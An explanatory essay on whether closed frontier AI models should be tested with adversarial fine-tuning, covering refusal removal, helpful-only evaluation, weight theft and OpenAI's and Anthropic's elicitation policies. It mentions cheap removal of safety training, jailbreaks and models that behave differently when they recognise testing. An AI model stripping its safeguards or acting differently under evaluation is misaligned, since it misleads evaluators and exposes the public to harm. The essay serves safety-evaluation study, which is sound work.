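# Should closed frontier AI models be tested as if adversaries could fine-tune them?

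## Closed models, fine-tuning and dangerous capability tests

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or cause other large-scale harm. The results help the developer decide how strong the safeguards need to be. Some of these models are free for anyone to download, while others run only on servers that the developer or a business partner controls. Customers of the second kind send text and get text back without handling the model. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it, for instance to make it better at planning attacks, and many researchers hold that testers of downloadable models should try such retraining before release. It is much less obvious whether testers should do the same for a model that nobody outside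 the company is meant to hold.

### Weights and who holds them

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in connected layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A training program runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. It repeats this until the weights store what the network needs to continue a sentence, write a program or explain a chemical reaction.

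Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights avoids that expense and doesn't have to gather the data or repeat the years of research behind the training method. RAND listed only two other things they would need. The first is computing power to run the model, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The second is the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, which an attacker might be able to infer from the weights.

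An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and retrain. A closed model's developer keeps the weights secret and offers the model only through its own or a partner's servers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes several levels of access to closed models. At the lowest level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the next, they can use it through a single application, such as a chatbot, and at the one after that, customers can connect their own software to it. Above these is access to a fine-tuning interface, which lets customers retrain the model on the developer's servers without receiving its weights. The weights themselves are available only at levels beyond this.

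A company that runs a model on its own servers can see incoming requests, filter requests and answers, suspend a customer who seems to be planning a crime, and replace a faulty version for everyone at once. None of these controls apply to someone who has the weights on their own machines. They can ask the model anything, as often as they like, with nobody watching. They can also study its internal workings, change the weights, and share copies that the developer can't recall.

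Having the weights of a very large model does not make it easy to exploit, though. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that serving and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

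### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects example requests, each paired with the answer the model should give. A program feeds each request to the model, compares the output with the desired answer, and slightly raises or lowers each weight it is allowed to change to make the desired answer more likely. After many such steps, the model tends to give answers like those in the examples, even to requests that were not among them.

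The other common form is reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of example answers. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This suits tasks where success is easier to recognise than to demonstrate. For example, a trainer who cannot solve a hard programming problem can still check whether the model's program runs correctly.

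Both forms need far less computing power than the original training. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of that training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can already read, write and reason about chemistry or code, so fine-tuning only has to redirect those abilities or improve a few of them, which takes fewer examples and steps. Some methods reduce the computation further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

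The cost of fine-tuning depends on what the trainer wants to change. Undoing a developer's safety training can be very cheap. Lermen and colleagues removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, according to the survey of such attacks in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Researchers have since tried to build open-weight models that resist harmful retraining, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites studies in which fewer than 100 examples reversed those protections.

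Making a model markedly better at a difficult task costs more. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. They assumed that the attacker had strong technical skills, could collect specialised data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Most criminals could not afford that budget, but it is far smaller than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give as the cost of developing a leading system.

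Wallace and colleagues distinguished two kinds of retraining. To remove refusals, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, while keeping its scores on general science questions. To improve its biology skills, they trained it further on specialist datasets and on searching the web for answers. This second kind is task-specific fine-tuning, which aims to make a model as good as possible at one kind of work. The distinction matters because removing refusals does not necessarily make a model more capable.

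### What a low score can mean

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone do serious harm. Testers rarely ask a model to carry out the harm itself, so they use substitute tasks. In biology, these include finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or answering questions about practical know-how that scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down. In cybersecurity, a common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Longer exercises put the model in a simulated computer network, where it must chain many steps together.

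The results feed into the safety policies that many developers have published. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Wallace and colleagues describe OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology as the point at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). When a model comes close to a threshold, all three policies call for tighter security around its weights and limits on how the company offers it to customers.

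No single test score is enough to show whether a model has reached such a threshold, because a model that can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may not be able to guide a novice through it. But scores are a large part of the evidence, and a developer whose model scores low can avoid expensive precautions, so it is important to know why a score is low.

A model that scores low on a dangerous capability test may lack the ability, or it may have refused to answer. Developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that block a request or an answer. A refusal earns no marks, even if the model could have answered correctly. When Wallace and colleagues gave the released gpt-oss a biology test with long written answers, it scored 0.0 because it declined to answer. After they retrained it, it scored above the human experts on the same test. On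 tests of debugging laboratory procedures, the model stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness, which is much better evidence of a real limit.

Weak elicitation is another possible cause. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. Testers can reword the instructions, give the model a web browser or other tools, let it reason for longer, allow it several attempts, or fine-tune it. A model that fails a hacking challenge when it can't run code might pass with a terminal and an hour to work. Not every addition helps. Wallace and colleagues found no further improvement when they had many copies of their model answer the same multiple-choice questions and took the most popular answer. But a tester who has tried only a few plain prompts cannot tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model or of the test.

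Outside testers have particular trouble here because they often use the same guarded service as customers. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the guardrails on a public service can hide how capable a model is. Reading the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, can help testers distinguish a model that works out the solution but declines to give it from one that never finds it. According to Bengio and colleagues, models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do.

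The usual way to get around refusals in testing is to use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a version may not exist unless the developer makes it specially, because companies often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. Developers' labels also need checking, since Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests. Even a helpful-only model that never refuses shows only the skill it gained from ordinary training, because nobody has tried to make it good at the dangerous task.

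### One model, three results

Suppose a company sells access to a model called Larch through its own servers and has no plans to publish the weights. The company tests Larch with 100 questions about troubleshooting failed virology experiments, and its policy treats 60 correct answers as a sign that the model has reached the capability threshold for biology. If Larch reaches the threshold, the company must screen customers more strictly and spend heavily on securing the weights.

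One tester gives Larch 100 questions, prompting it as a customer would. Larch refuses 70 and gets 14 of the other 30 right. Another tester prompts a helpful-only version, which attempts all 100 and gets 48 right. A third fine-tunes the helpful-only version for several weeks on solved laboratory problems, after which it gets 66 right.

| What the tester did | Questions refused | Correct answers out of 100 |
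|---|---|---|
| Prompted Larch as sold | 70 | 14 |
| Prompted a helpful-only version | 0 | 48 |
| Fine-tuned the helpful-only version for the task | 0 | 66 |

None of the testers made a mistake, but the company's decision depends on whose result it uses. The 14 comes from an as-deployed test, which measures what outsiders can get through the access they actually have. It will be too low if customers learn to talk Larch out of its refusals. The 48 allows for that and is still below the threshold. Only the 66, which comes from a worst-case test of what someone holding the weights could achieve, would oblige the company to act. The model that scored 66 exists only on the tester's machines. If no outsider can ever retrain Larch, acting on the 66 means paying for protection against something that cannot happen, but if an outsider can, relying on the 48 exposes the public to a model more dangerous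 than the one the company thought it was guarding.

Had Larch been an open-weight model, there would be little to argue about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include its potential for harm after malicious fine-tuning, because anyone can do the fine-tuning once the weights are public. For a closed model, the case for letting the 66 decide rests on there being some way for an outsider to do what the tester did, or to get hold of a model just as capable. There are three candidates:

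- **Fine-tuning services:** the company may offer a fine-tuning interface, and a customer could use it to retrain the model for harm.
- **Theft:** an intruder or a disloyal employee may steal the weights.
- **Later publication:** the company may eventually publish the weights, or another developer may publish the weights of a model that can do the same things.

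## What question a capability test answers

The more access Larch's testers had, the more they could do to the model and the higher it scored. Attackers also differ in what they can do to a model, so "how dangerous is this model?" has no single answer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says dangerous capability tests are meant to find out what a model can enable "a particular actor" to accomplish. Testers therefore have to state the actor's skill, type of access to the model and budget.

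The number of attempts a model gets can by itself change the answer. Wallace and colleagues repeatedly tested gpt-oss on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own machines might be able to make that many attempts. An intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not, because hundreds of failures would risk giving them away.

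### Two tests and a ceiling

In an as-deployed test, the safeguards are running and testers may do whatever a customer could. They can reword requests, look for jailbreaks (tricks that get past refusals) and connect the model to other software. If the company sells fine-tuning, testers can also fine-tune the model, but only through the same service and under the same rules as customers. In a worst-case test, testers can remove every filter, retrain the model on any data they can collect, and run it for as long as they can pay for the computing, as someone who had the model's weights could.

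Some notation makes the two tests easier to compare. Take an actor with a given level of skill and a given budget, and call their access route r. On that route they can choose among many courses of action, such as writing better prompts, adding tools or retraining the model. Let S(a) be the model's score on a dangerous capability test after the actor has taken course a. Then C(r) is the most capability the actor can extract:

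C(r) = the highest S(a) among all the courses of action the actor can afford on route r

A thief with the weights can send the model the same prompts as a customer and can also retrain it. Extra options can't lower a maximum, so C(stolen weights) is at least as high as C(ordinary use). This holds only if the thief has enough chips to run the model. A thief with too few might get more from an ordinary subscription.

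Nobody can try every course of action, so a test score is only an estimate of C(r). If testers use only methods that the actor also has, the actor may find a prompt or a dataset that the testers missed, and C(r) may be higher than the score. For this reason, Tse and colleagues hold that ordinary prompting tests give only a lower bound on the worst case for an open-weight model. If testers use methods that the actor lacks, the score may be higher than anything the actor could reach. A high score is then weak evidence of what customers can do today, but a low score is much more reassuring, because if a model still fails after experts have retrained it for the task, a customer who can only type prompts will probably fail too.

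### One threshold, four routes

Suppose a company sets its capability threshold for cyberattacks at 50% on some test. It sells access to a closed model that scores 5% as released. A helpful-only version scores 40%, and a version fine-tuned for the task scores 55%.

The 5%, like Larch's 14%, measures only what customers get while the refusals hold. The 40% is an estimate of what they could get with a jailbreak that removed every refusal. That is still ten points below the threshold, so the company can argue that ordinary customers will not reach it even if the safeguards fail completely. This argument depends on the testers' prompts and tools being about as good as an attacker's, and ten points is not a large margin if they were worse.

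The 55% result shows that someone with the testers' data, skill and computing budget can get the same weights past the threshold. It doesn't show that the company's customers can do so, but the company would be wrong to tell its security team that a thief would obtain a model below the threshold.

| Access route | What the actor can do | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Prompt the released model and try to defeat its refusals | Probably below the threshold, even if every refusal fails |
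| Customer fine-tuning | Retrain the model through the company's service, within its limits | No conclusion until someone tests the service itself |
| Stolen weights | Retrain and alter the model freely | Above the threshold for a thief as capable as the testers |
| Published weights | The same, but open to everyone and with no end date | Above the threshold, with 55% as a minimum |

The customer fine-tuning row is difficult to fill in because the result depends on how the service is run. A service that accepts any data and allows long training runs might let a customer get close to 55%, while one that screens the data and limits the training might keep them at 40% or below. The company can find out how far a customer could get only by trying to misuse its own service.

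A company that doesn't sell fine-tuning therefore doesn't need the 55% score to judge whether its service is safe to offer. It does need the score to decide whether to publish the model's weights, or to judge what a thief would gain by stealing them.

Zach Stein-Perlman draws a similar distinction in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a review of how AI companies test their models. He argues that the right amount of elicitation and the right safety margin depend on whether the threat is misuse of the service or a stolen, leaked or escaped model. For misuse of the service, they also depend on how much access users have and whether the company can correct the model after release.

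If a model's weights are published, C(r) can also keep rising after the test. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post gave the example of o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. If a developer tests a model and publishes its weights before learning to reproduce that kind of training, other people can apply the method later, and the original tests will have underestimated what they can build. The same could happen with stolen weights, although fewer people would be working on them.

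### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can raise a score by removing refusals, by bringing out an ability the model already has, or by teaching it a new one. A helpful-only model shows only the effect of removing refusals. In the example, this raises the score from 5% to 40%, so the further rise to 55% must come from the other two effects.

Bowen and colleagues showed that a model's willingness to answer harmful requests can change while its knowledge stays the same. They fine-tuned five of Meta's Llama 3 models on a small dataset containing 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the largest, refused 85% of the requests in a standard set of harmful prompts before the training and 6% afterward. Its score on WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be useful for weapons, stayed at 64%.

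A model may also have an ability that it seldom uses well. It may know the relevant facts but stop searching too early, or find a promising way into a computer system and then abandon it. Training on similar tasks can correct these habits while adding little new knowledge. In the biology experiments by Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and using a web browser.

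The same approach gained them almost nothing in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking challenges, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and the fine-tuned version did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version completed an exercise in a simulated network without hints. Many of the failures had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up and guessing. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised, since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for such general work. Their result suggests that fine-tuning may add little to a helpful-only score when the developer's ordinary training has already brought out most of what the model can do. But this is one result on a 2025 model, and they acknowledged that their training data was limited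 and their tools were basic.

Teaching a model something new is harder, because the knowledge has to come from the training data. To improve gpt-oss at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, Wallace and colleagues had another model insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They noted that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of their biology datasets. They thought that restoring the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have raised the scores further, but they did not try it.

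If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, the scores alone can't show how much of the gain is new ability and how much was already in the weights. With enough training, almost any score might rise. The difference affects who could repeat the result. Someone with modest skills may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, but teaching it a new one takes someone who can supply the missing knowledge and who therefore needs the model less.

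A helpful-only model is a reasonable stand-in for a jailbroken one. In their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on most of these tests. That comparison is fair as long as o3 stays on OpenAI's servers, but a thief with its weights could fine-tune it too, and the study did not measure how it would then score.

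### Publishing more than one score

Stein-Perlman listed further training on similar tasks as a "bonus" in his recommendations for testers. A reader objected in the comments under *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* that such training is a standard way to find the maximum performance of a general model. The reader suspected that anyone who skipped it did not really want to see what the model could do. The reader accepted one reason to skip it, that a company may want to measure what its users will experience, but pointed out that many closed models come with a fine-tuning service.

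The same reader proposed sorting the tests into two categories. "Mitigated" results would show the hazard with enforceable protections in place, as on a secure server, and "unmitigated" results would show it as if someone had stolen the weights or the company had released them. Customer fine-tuning counts as mitigated if the company controls the data and the training, while unrestricted fine-tuning counts as unmitigated. The reader said companies had not kept the categories separate. In the reader's view, OpenAI's "unmitigated" results came from a model that already had a first round of protections, though testers had not yet found the holes in them.

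Bowen and colleagues also want two sets of results, but they divide them differently. They ask companies to publish evaluations from before and after "mitigation", their word for safety training and filters. A pre-mitigation model is in effect a helpful-only one.

They argue for publishing both results because neither is enough to plan with alone. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses to use them may be suitable for a guarded service, but its developer still has to protect the weights and needs highly reliable safeguards before selling fine-tuning. If a model complies with dangerous requests but can't help much with them, it may be safe to offer now, though its weak refusals suggest that more capable successors could be dangerous.

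One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so if it can show that the model lacks the ability, or that it always refuses, the other test seems redundant. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusals can fail, and that the results also help companies and governments decide what to work on next. A second objection is that building a helpful-only version for testing creates another dangerous model that could be stolen. Bowen and colleagues accept that risk and recommend strict security for these versions.

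When Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies' safety reports in early 2025, they found that few covered both conditions:

- **OpenAI** reported both for o1, including detailed results on chemical, biological and nuclear questions.
- **Anthropic** tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often these still refused, and reported no results for the guarded versions.
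- **Google** reported only on the guarded version of Gemini 1.5.
- **Meta** summed up its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence that left unclear which version it had tested.
- **DeepSeek and Alibaba** published no detailed results for either condition.

Unlike Anthropic, the outside testers METR and the UK AI Safety Institute had mainly tested guarded versions. Bowen and colleagues thought this might be because the testers had little access to anything else.

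Bowen and colleagues tested four models to show how two results could guide a decision. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge using multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, which the released models almost never refused. They then rewrote some of the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied with 39 of them.

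| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, applies limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it describes as arbitrary. Under those limits, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards, while o1 may be suitable for a guarded service if OpenAI protects its weights. Bowen and colleagues also suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as open-weight models.

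The scores don't fully support that last suggestion. The 55% and 45% came from prompting, and nobody had trained either model to be better at dangerous chemistry. They correspond to the helpful-only score in the earlier example, and Claude's was only five points below the limit. Bowen and colleagues say that a pre-mitigation model should at minimum comply with every request it can fulfil. Ideally, they say, it should show the model's full capabilities, and they note that test results are only lower bounds. A company could meet the minimum without ever producing the fine-tuned score that the LessWrong reader's "unmitigated" category would require.

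Leaving out fine-tuning can make a set of tests misleading as well as incomplete. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models' risks when they leave task-specific versions untested. A commenter on that post who had worked on early dangerous capability tests recalled warning colleagues in 2022 that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. That warning is too strong for a test of a service with safeguards, where a low score after a serious attempt at jailbreaking is useful evidence, but it is fair when a company uses the same score to decide how well to protect the weights.

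### Closed models that are harder to classify

Some closed models have more than one access route, and a single as-deployed test will not cover every route. For example, a developer may let a partner run its model in the partner's cloud, where customers might face different filters or have different fine-tuning options. A test of the developer's own service would not show what those customers can do. The partner's machines may also hold a copy of the weights, which a thief could steal instead of the developer's copy. C(stolen weights) is the same wherever the theft happens, although the likelihood of a theft may change.

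When a company uses a model only internally, its staff may have deeper access than any customer would. If researchers can retrain the model for particular tasks, a test of their actual access must include that retraining, which makes it almost the same as a worst-case test. Bowen and colleagues warn that insiders can compromise weights, and that the danger is greatest where a company keeps unguarded versions for research. Some of the most capable versions may already exist inside companies. In the discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, one participant noted that companies sometimes have specialised versions that they do not appear to test. CSIS adds that the actor can occasionally be the model itself. The relevant access is then whatever the company lets the model do, such as running code or reaching the internet.

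A company may also restrict a model to customers it has vetted, such as security firms or virology laboratories. Vetting makes malicious use less likely but does not lower C(r), which may even be higher than for the public if the company relaxes its filters for these customers. In the example with the 50% threshold, a vetted customer whose requests were never refused could reach about 40%, so the company would need to test the version these customers receive. If it also let them fine-tune without limits, they could reach 55%. Someone who stole a vetted customer's password would get the same access, but every request would still pass through the company's servers, and the company could close the account.

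## What developers have promised to test

Frontier AI companies choose for themselves which attacker their capability tests should imitate. They record the choice in their safety policies, usually in a paragraph or two on elicitation, and it determines whether anyone produces a fine-tuned score like Larch's 66. These promises are largely voluntary and companies revise them often, so one made in 2023 may no longer hold.

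OpenAI promised in 2023 to test fine-tuned versions of its models, even though its leading models were closed. It narrowed that promise in 2025. Anthropic told its testers to assume that someone might steal the weights but did not require them to try everything a thief could do.

### OpenAI's promise in 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023. OpenAI (2023) promised to rate its frontier models from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. Each model would get two ratings in each area, a "pre-mitigation" rating without safeguards and a "post-mitigation" rating with them.

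For the pre-mitigation rating, OpenAI wanted to measure the "worst known case", a model tailored to the danger in question. Testers would run the evaluations on base models with carefully written prompts and on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". A misuse vector is a way of doing harm with the model, such as breaking into computer networks. Removing the model's refusals alone would not have satisfied this wording, because the fine-tuning had to target a particular kind of harm.

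OpenAI did not make these tests depend on whether it would publish the weights. It argued that fine-tuning and other specialised improvements may bring out more of a model's ability in one area, so a test without them could miss the worst case. But it promised to test only the worst "known" case, meaning the worst version its own staff knew how to make, and an attacker might know something they didn't.

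OpenAI used the pre-mitigation rating to decide on security and the post-mitigation rating to decide on release. If a model's pre-mitigation rating reached "high", or seemed likely to, OpenAI would strengthen its defences against theft, for instance by letting fewer employees reach the weights. It would deploy only models whose post-mitigation rating was "medium" or lower. This division was sensible because the safeguards that restrain customers would not restrain someone who stole the weights.

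Taken literally, the promise also called for a lot of fine-tuning. OpenAI planned to repeat the evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better methods as well as more computing power. If it grew sixteenfold during development, that would be four doublings, and testing four risk areas each time would require about 16 fine-tuned models, each with its own training data. But OpenAI set no minimum for the data or computing power used to fine-tune each model, so even a brief attempt would have met the promise.

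### The narrower promise of 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) set a different standard. Tests should now come close to showing everything that the attackers in OpenAI's threat model could get out of a model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). They should then tailor these measures to the level of access OpenAI expects attackers to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

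The expected test for a closed model therefore uses a helpful-only version with good tools. For an open-weight model, the expected test also includes fine-tuning, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss later that year.

Customers' fine-tuning falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI gives the release of weights only as an example, so a fine-tuning interface could also count as expected access. Elsewhere in the framework, it lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can trigger a new assessment of an existing model if they make the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI makes that judgment, leaving ambiguous cases to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results and recommends safeguards.

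Under a footnote, a model that OpenAI itself fine-tunes will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the company has already found the original model to be below its "High" threshold, unless there is reason to believe that the fine-tuned model's capability has risen significantly. In the earlier cyberattack example, the threshold is 50%, the helpful-only score is 40% and the fine-tuned score is 55%. The original model is below the threshold, so the fine-tuned version would ordinarily pass too. The 55% score would be the clearest reason to stop it, but nobody has to run the test that produces that score. A team that had deliberately trained the model on hacking would presumably expect it to improve and ask for a new assessment, but a team that had trained it on ordinary programming might not.

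The new wording is weakest on theft. OpenAI requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" in any of the areas it tracks, which since version 2 have been biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. But testers decide whether a model has reached "High" using elicitation that matches the access people are expected to have. OpenAI doesn't expect to release a closed model's weights, so on a plain reading testers wouldn't fine-tune it. The resulting score is meant to measure what customers could do with the model, but it also determines how well OpenAI protects the weights from theft.

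On a more generous reading, the adversaries in OpenAI's threat model could include a thief. The company says it bases its security controls on separate security threat models. But if the possibility of theft were enough to require fine-tuning, testers would have to fine-tune every closed model worth stealing, and there would be little point in singling out models whose weights will be released.

OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It says it accounts for this uncertainty and promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve, but it gives no figure for how far below a threshold a model must score.

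### The dispute over the change

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticised the company for backing away from a commitment to safety-test fine-tuned models without clearly saying so. He accepted that people can disagree about whether such tests are necessary.

The published documents support his point. In the elicitation entry of its list of changes, OpenAI wrote that it was providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and would consider a range of techniques. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement, advertised "clearer operational guidance" on how the company evaluates its models. Someone who read only the elicitation entry would think that OpenAI had explained its testing more fully, and would have to compare the entry with the 2023 text to find out that the company had also promised less.

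There is a reasonable case for the change. OpenAI said in version 2 that it was releasing better models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks to confirm their results. It did not give this as its reason for dropping the fine-tuned tests, but training a separate model for every danger is hard to fit into a fast release schedule. Some outside critics also thought parts of the old framework needed replacing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, called the old approach to misuse safeguards "deeply confused" and found that the new version did not have this problem. If the only question is what customers can do with a model, it makes sense to test it with the access they have.

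That defence doesn't cover theft of the weights. Under the 2023 framework, the fine-tuned score helped determine how well OpenAI protected its weights. Version 2 still tied security to dangerous capabilities but no longer required the fine-tuned score, which indicates what the model could do if a thief retrained it. OpenAI could have kept the fine-tuned tests for security decisions only, which would have saved work on release decisions without leaving this gap.

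It is not clear how much testing the change ended. Before version 2 appeared, Adler wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that OpenAI was the only company that had committed to testing task-specific versions, and that its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. He called the commitment "truly laudable" and argued that every leading company should adopt it, but he also thought intermediate steps were worthwhile for companies unwilling or unable to go that far.

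OpenAI was the only company that had promised in writing to include such fine-tuning in its tests, and version 2 of its policy withdrew that promise for closed models. If OpenAI was not running the tests, withdrawing the promise at least made its policy more accurate, but it also left critics with no text to hold the company to. The commenter who posts as Daniel had warned in 2022 that evaluations without fine-tuning would be worse than useless. Daniel remembered colleagues agreeing that they would "get there eventually" and would use weaker techniques for the time being. Almost three years later, Daniel was surprised and sad to find that such fine-tuning was still not the norm.

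### Anthropic's assumption that weights can be stolen

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, required the company to show through a comprehensive assessment that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". These enhancements include fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolds. If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

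The assessment had four parts:

- **Threat models:** testers had to identify the most likely and most serious combinations of attacker, method and harm, and show that they had not overlooked a substantial risk.
- **Evaluations:** they had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score was not caused by a badly designed test.
- **Elicitation:** they had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model.
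- **Forecasting:** they had to estimate informally whether more training or better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of testing.

In the third part, Anthropic told testers to "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" and therefore to test models without safety mechanisms that could hide their abilities. Unlike OpenAI's version 2, the instruction made no exception for models whose weights would stay secret.

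The policy assumed theft but asked only for tests of a model without safeguards, which is odd because a jailbreak gives an attacker roughly the same thing. It required only "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, minimizing refusal rates". This makes a model compliant and generally useful without making it especially good at virology or hacking.

Anthropic said in its policy that it would "consider" how much a thief with the resources of a realistic attacker could improve a stolen model through methods such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting. It did not specify whether it would measure the improvement, estimate it from results for similar models or make an informed guess. Only measuring it would produce a score for a fine-tuned model.

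The policy also limited how capable the assumed attacker could be. A footnote defined "widely accessible" techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group, and excluded any that need large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights might have both the infrastructure and the information.

In the same footnote, Anthropic said it would leave a safety margin below its thresholds in case someone modified a model through one of the company's own fine-tuning products, or stole it in the months after testing, and used it to create a model that reached one. Anthropic conceded that estimating these effects was "very difficult given the state of research today" and did not say how large the margin should be.

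For Anthropic, the headroom had to last only until the next assessment, which was due when a model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Even an unchanged model could need another assessment, because outsiders might have learned to draw out more of its capabilities.

Retesting is a better safeguard against customers' fine-tuning than against theft. Suppose Anthropic tests a model in January and leaves enough headroom for six months of progress. In July, new fine-tuning methods take the model over a threshold. The company can restrict its fine-tuning service and tighten its filters that week. But if someone copied the weights in May, Anthropic can do nothing about that copy, and whoever has it can keep applying new methods to it for years. Headroom meant to cover theft should therefore be larger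 than headroom that only has to last until the next test.

Anthropic's policy was more definite about how fine-tuning affects safeguards. It requires red-teaming when a model crosses a threshold, with testers attacking the deployed system to try to extract dangerous help. Anthropic warned in a footnote that such tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if it released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation.

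### One model under three policies

The difference between these promises is easiest to see on a single closed model. Call the capability threshold T, the helpful-only score H and the score after task-specific fine-tuning F. Let m be the headroom that a company leaves for future improvements. In simplified form, a company would treat the model as below the threshold in these cases:

- OpenAI in 2023: F < T
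- OpenAI in 2025, for a closed model: H < T
- Anthropic in 2025: H + m < T

In the cyberattack example, T is 50%, H is 40% and F is 55%.

| Policy | Number compared with 50% | Result for the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 55% | Reaches the threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 40% | Stays below |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 40% plus headroom | Depends on the headroom |

Real decisions are less mechanical than this because all three policies combine several tests with expert judgement, and OpenAI's version 2 also makes some unstated allowance for uncertainty. Even so, the same model could get strong security under one policy and ordinary security under another.

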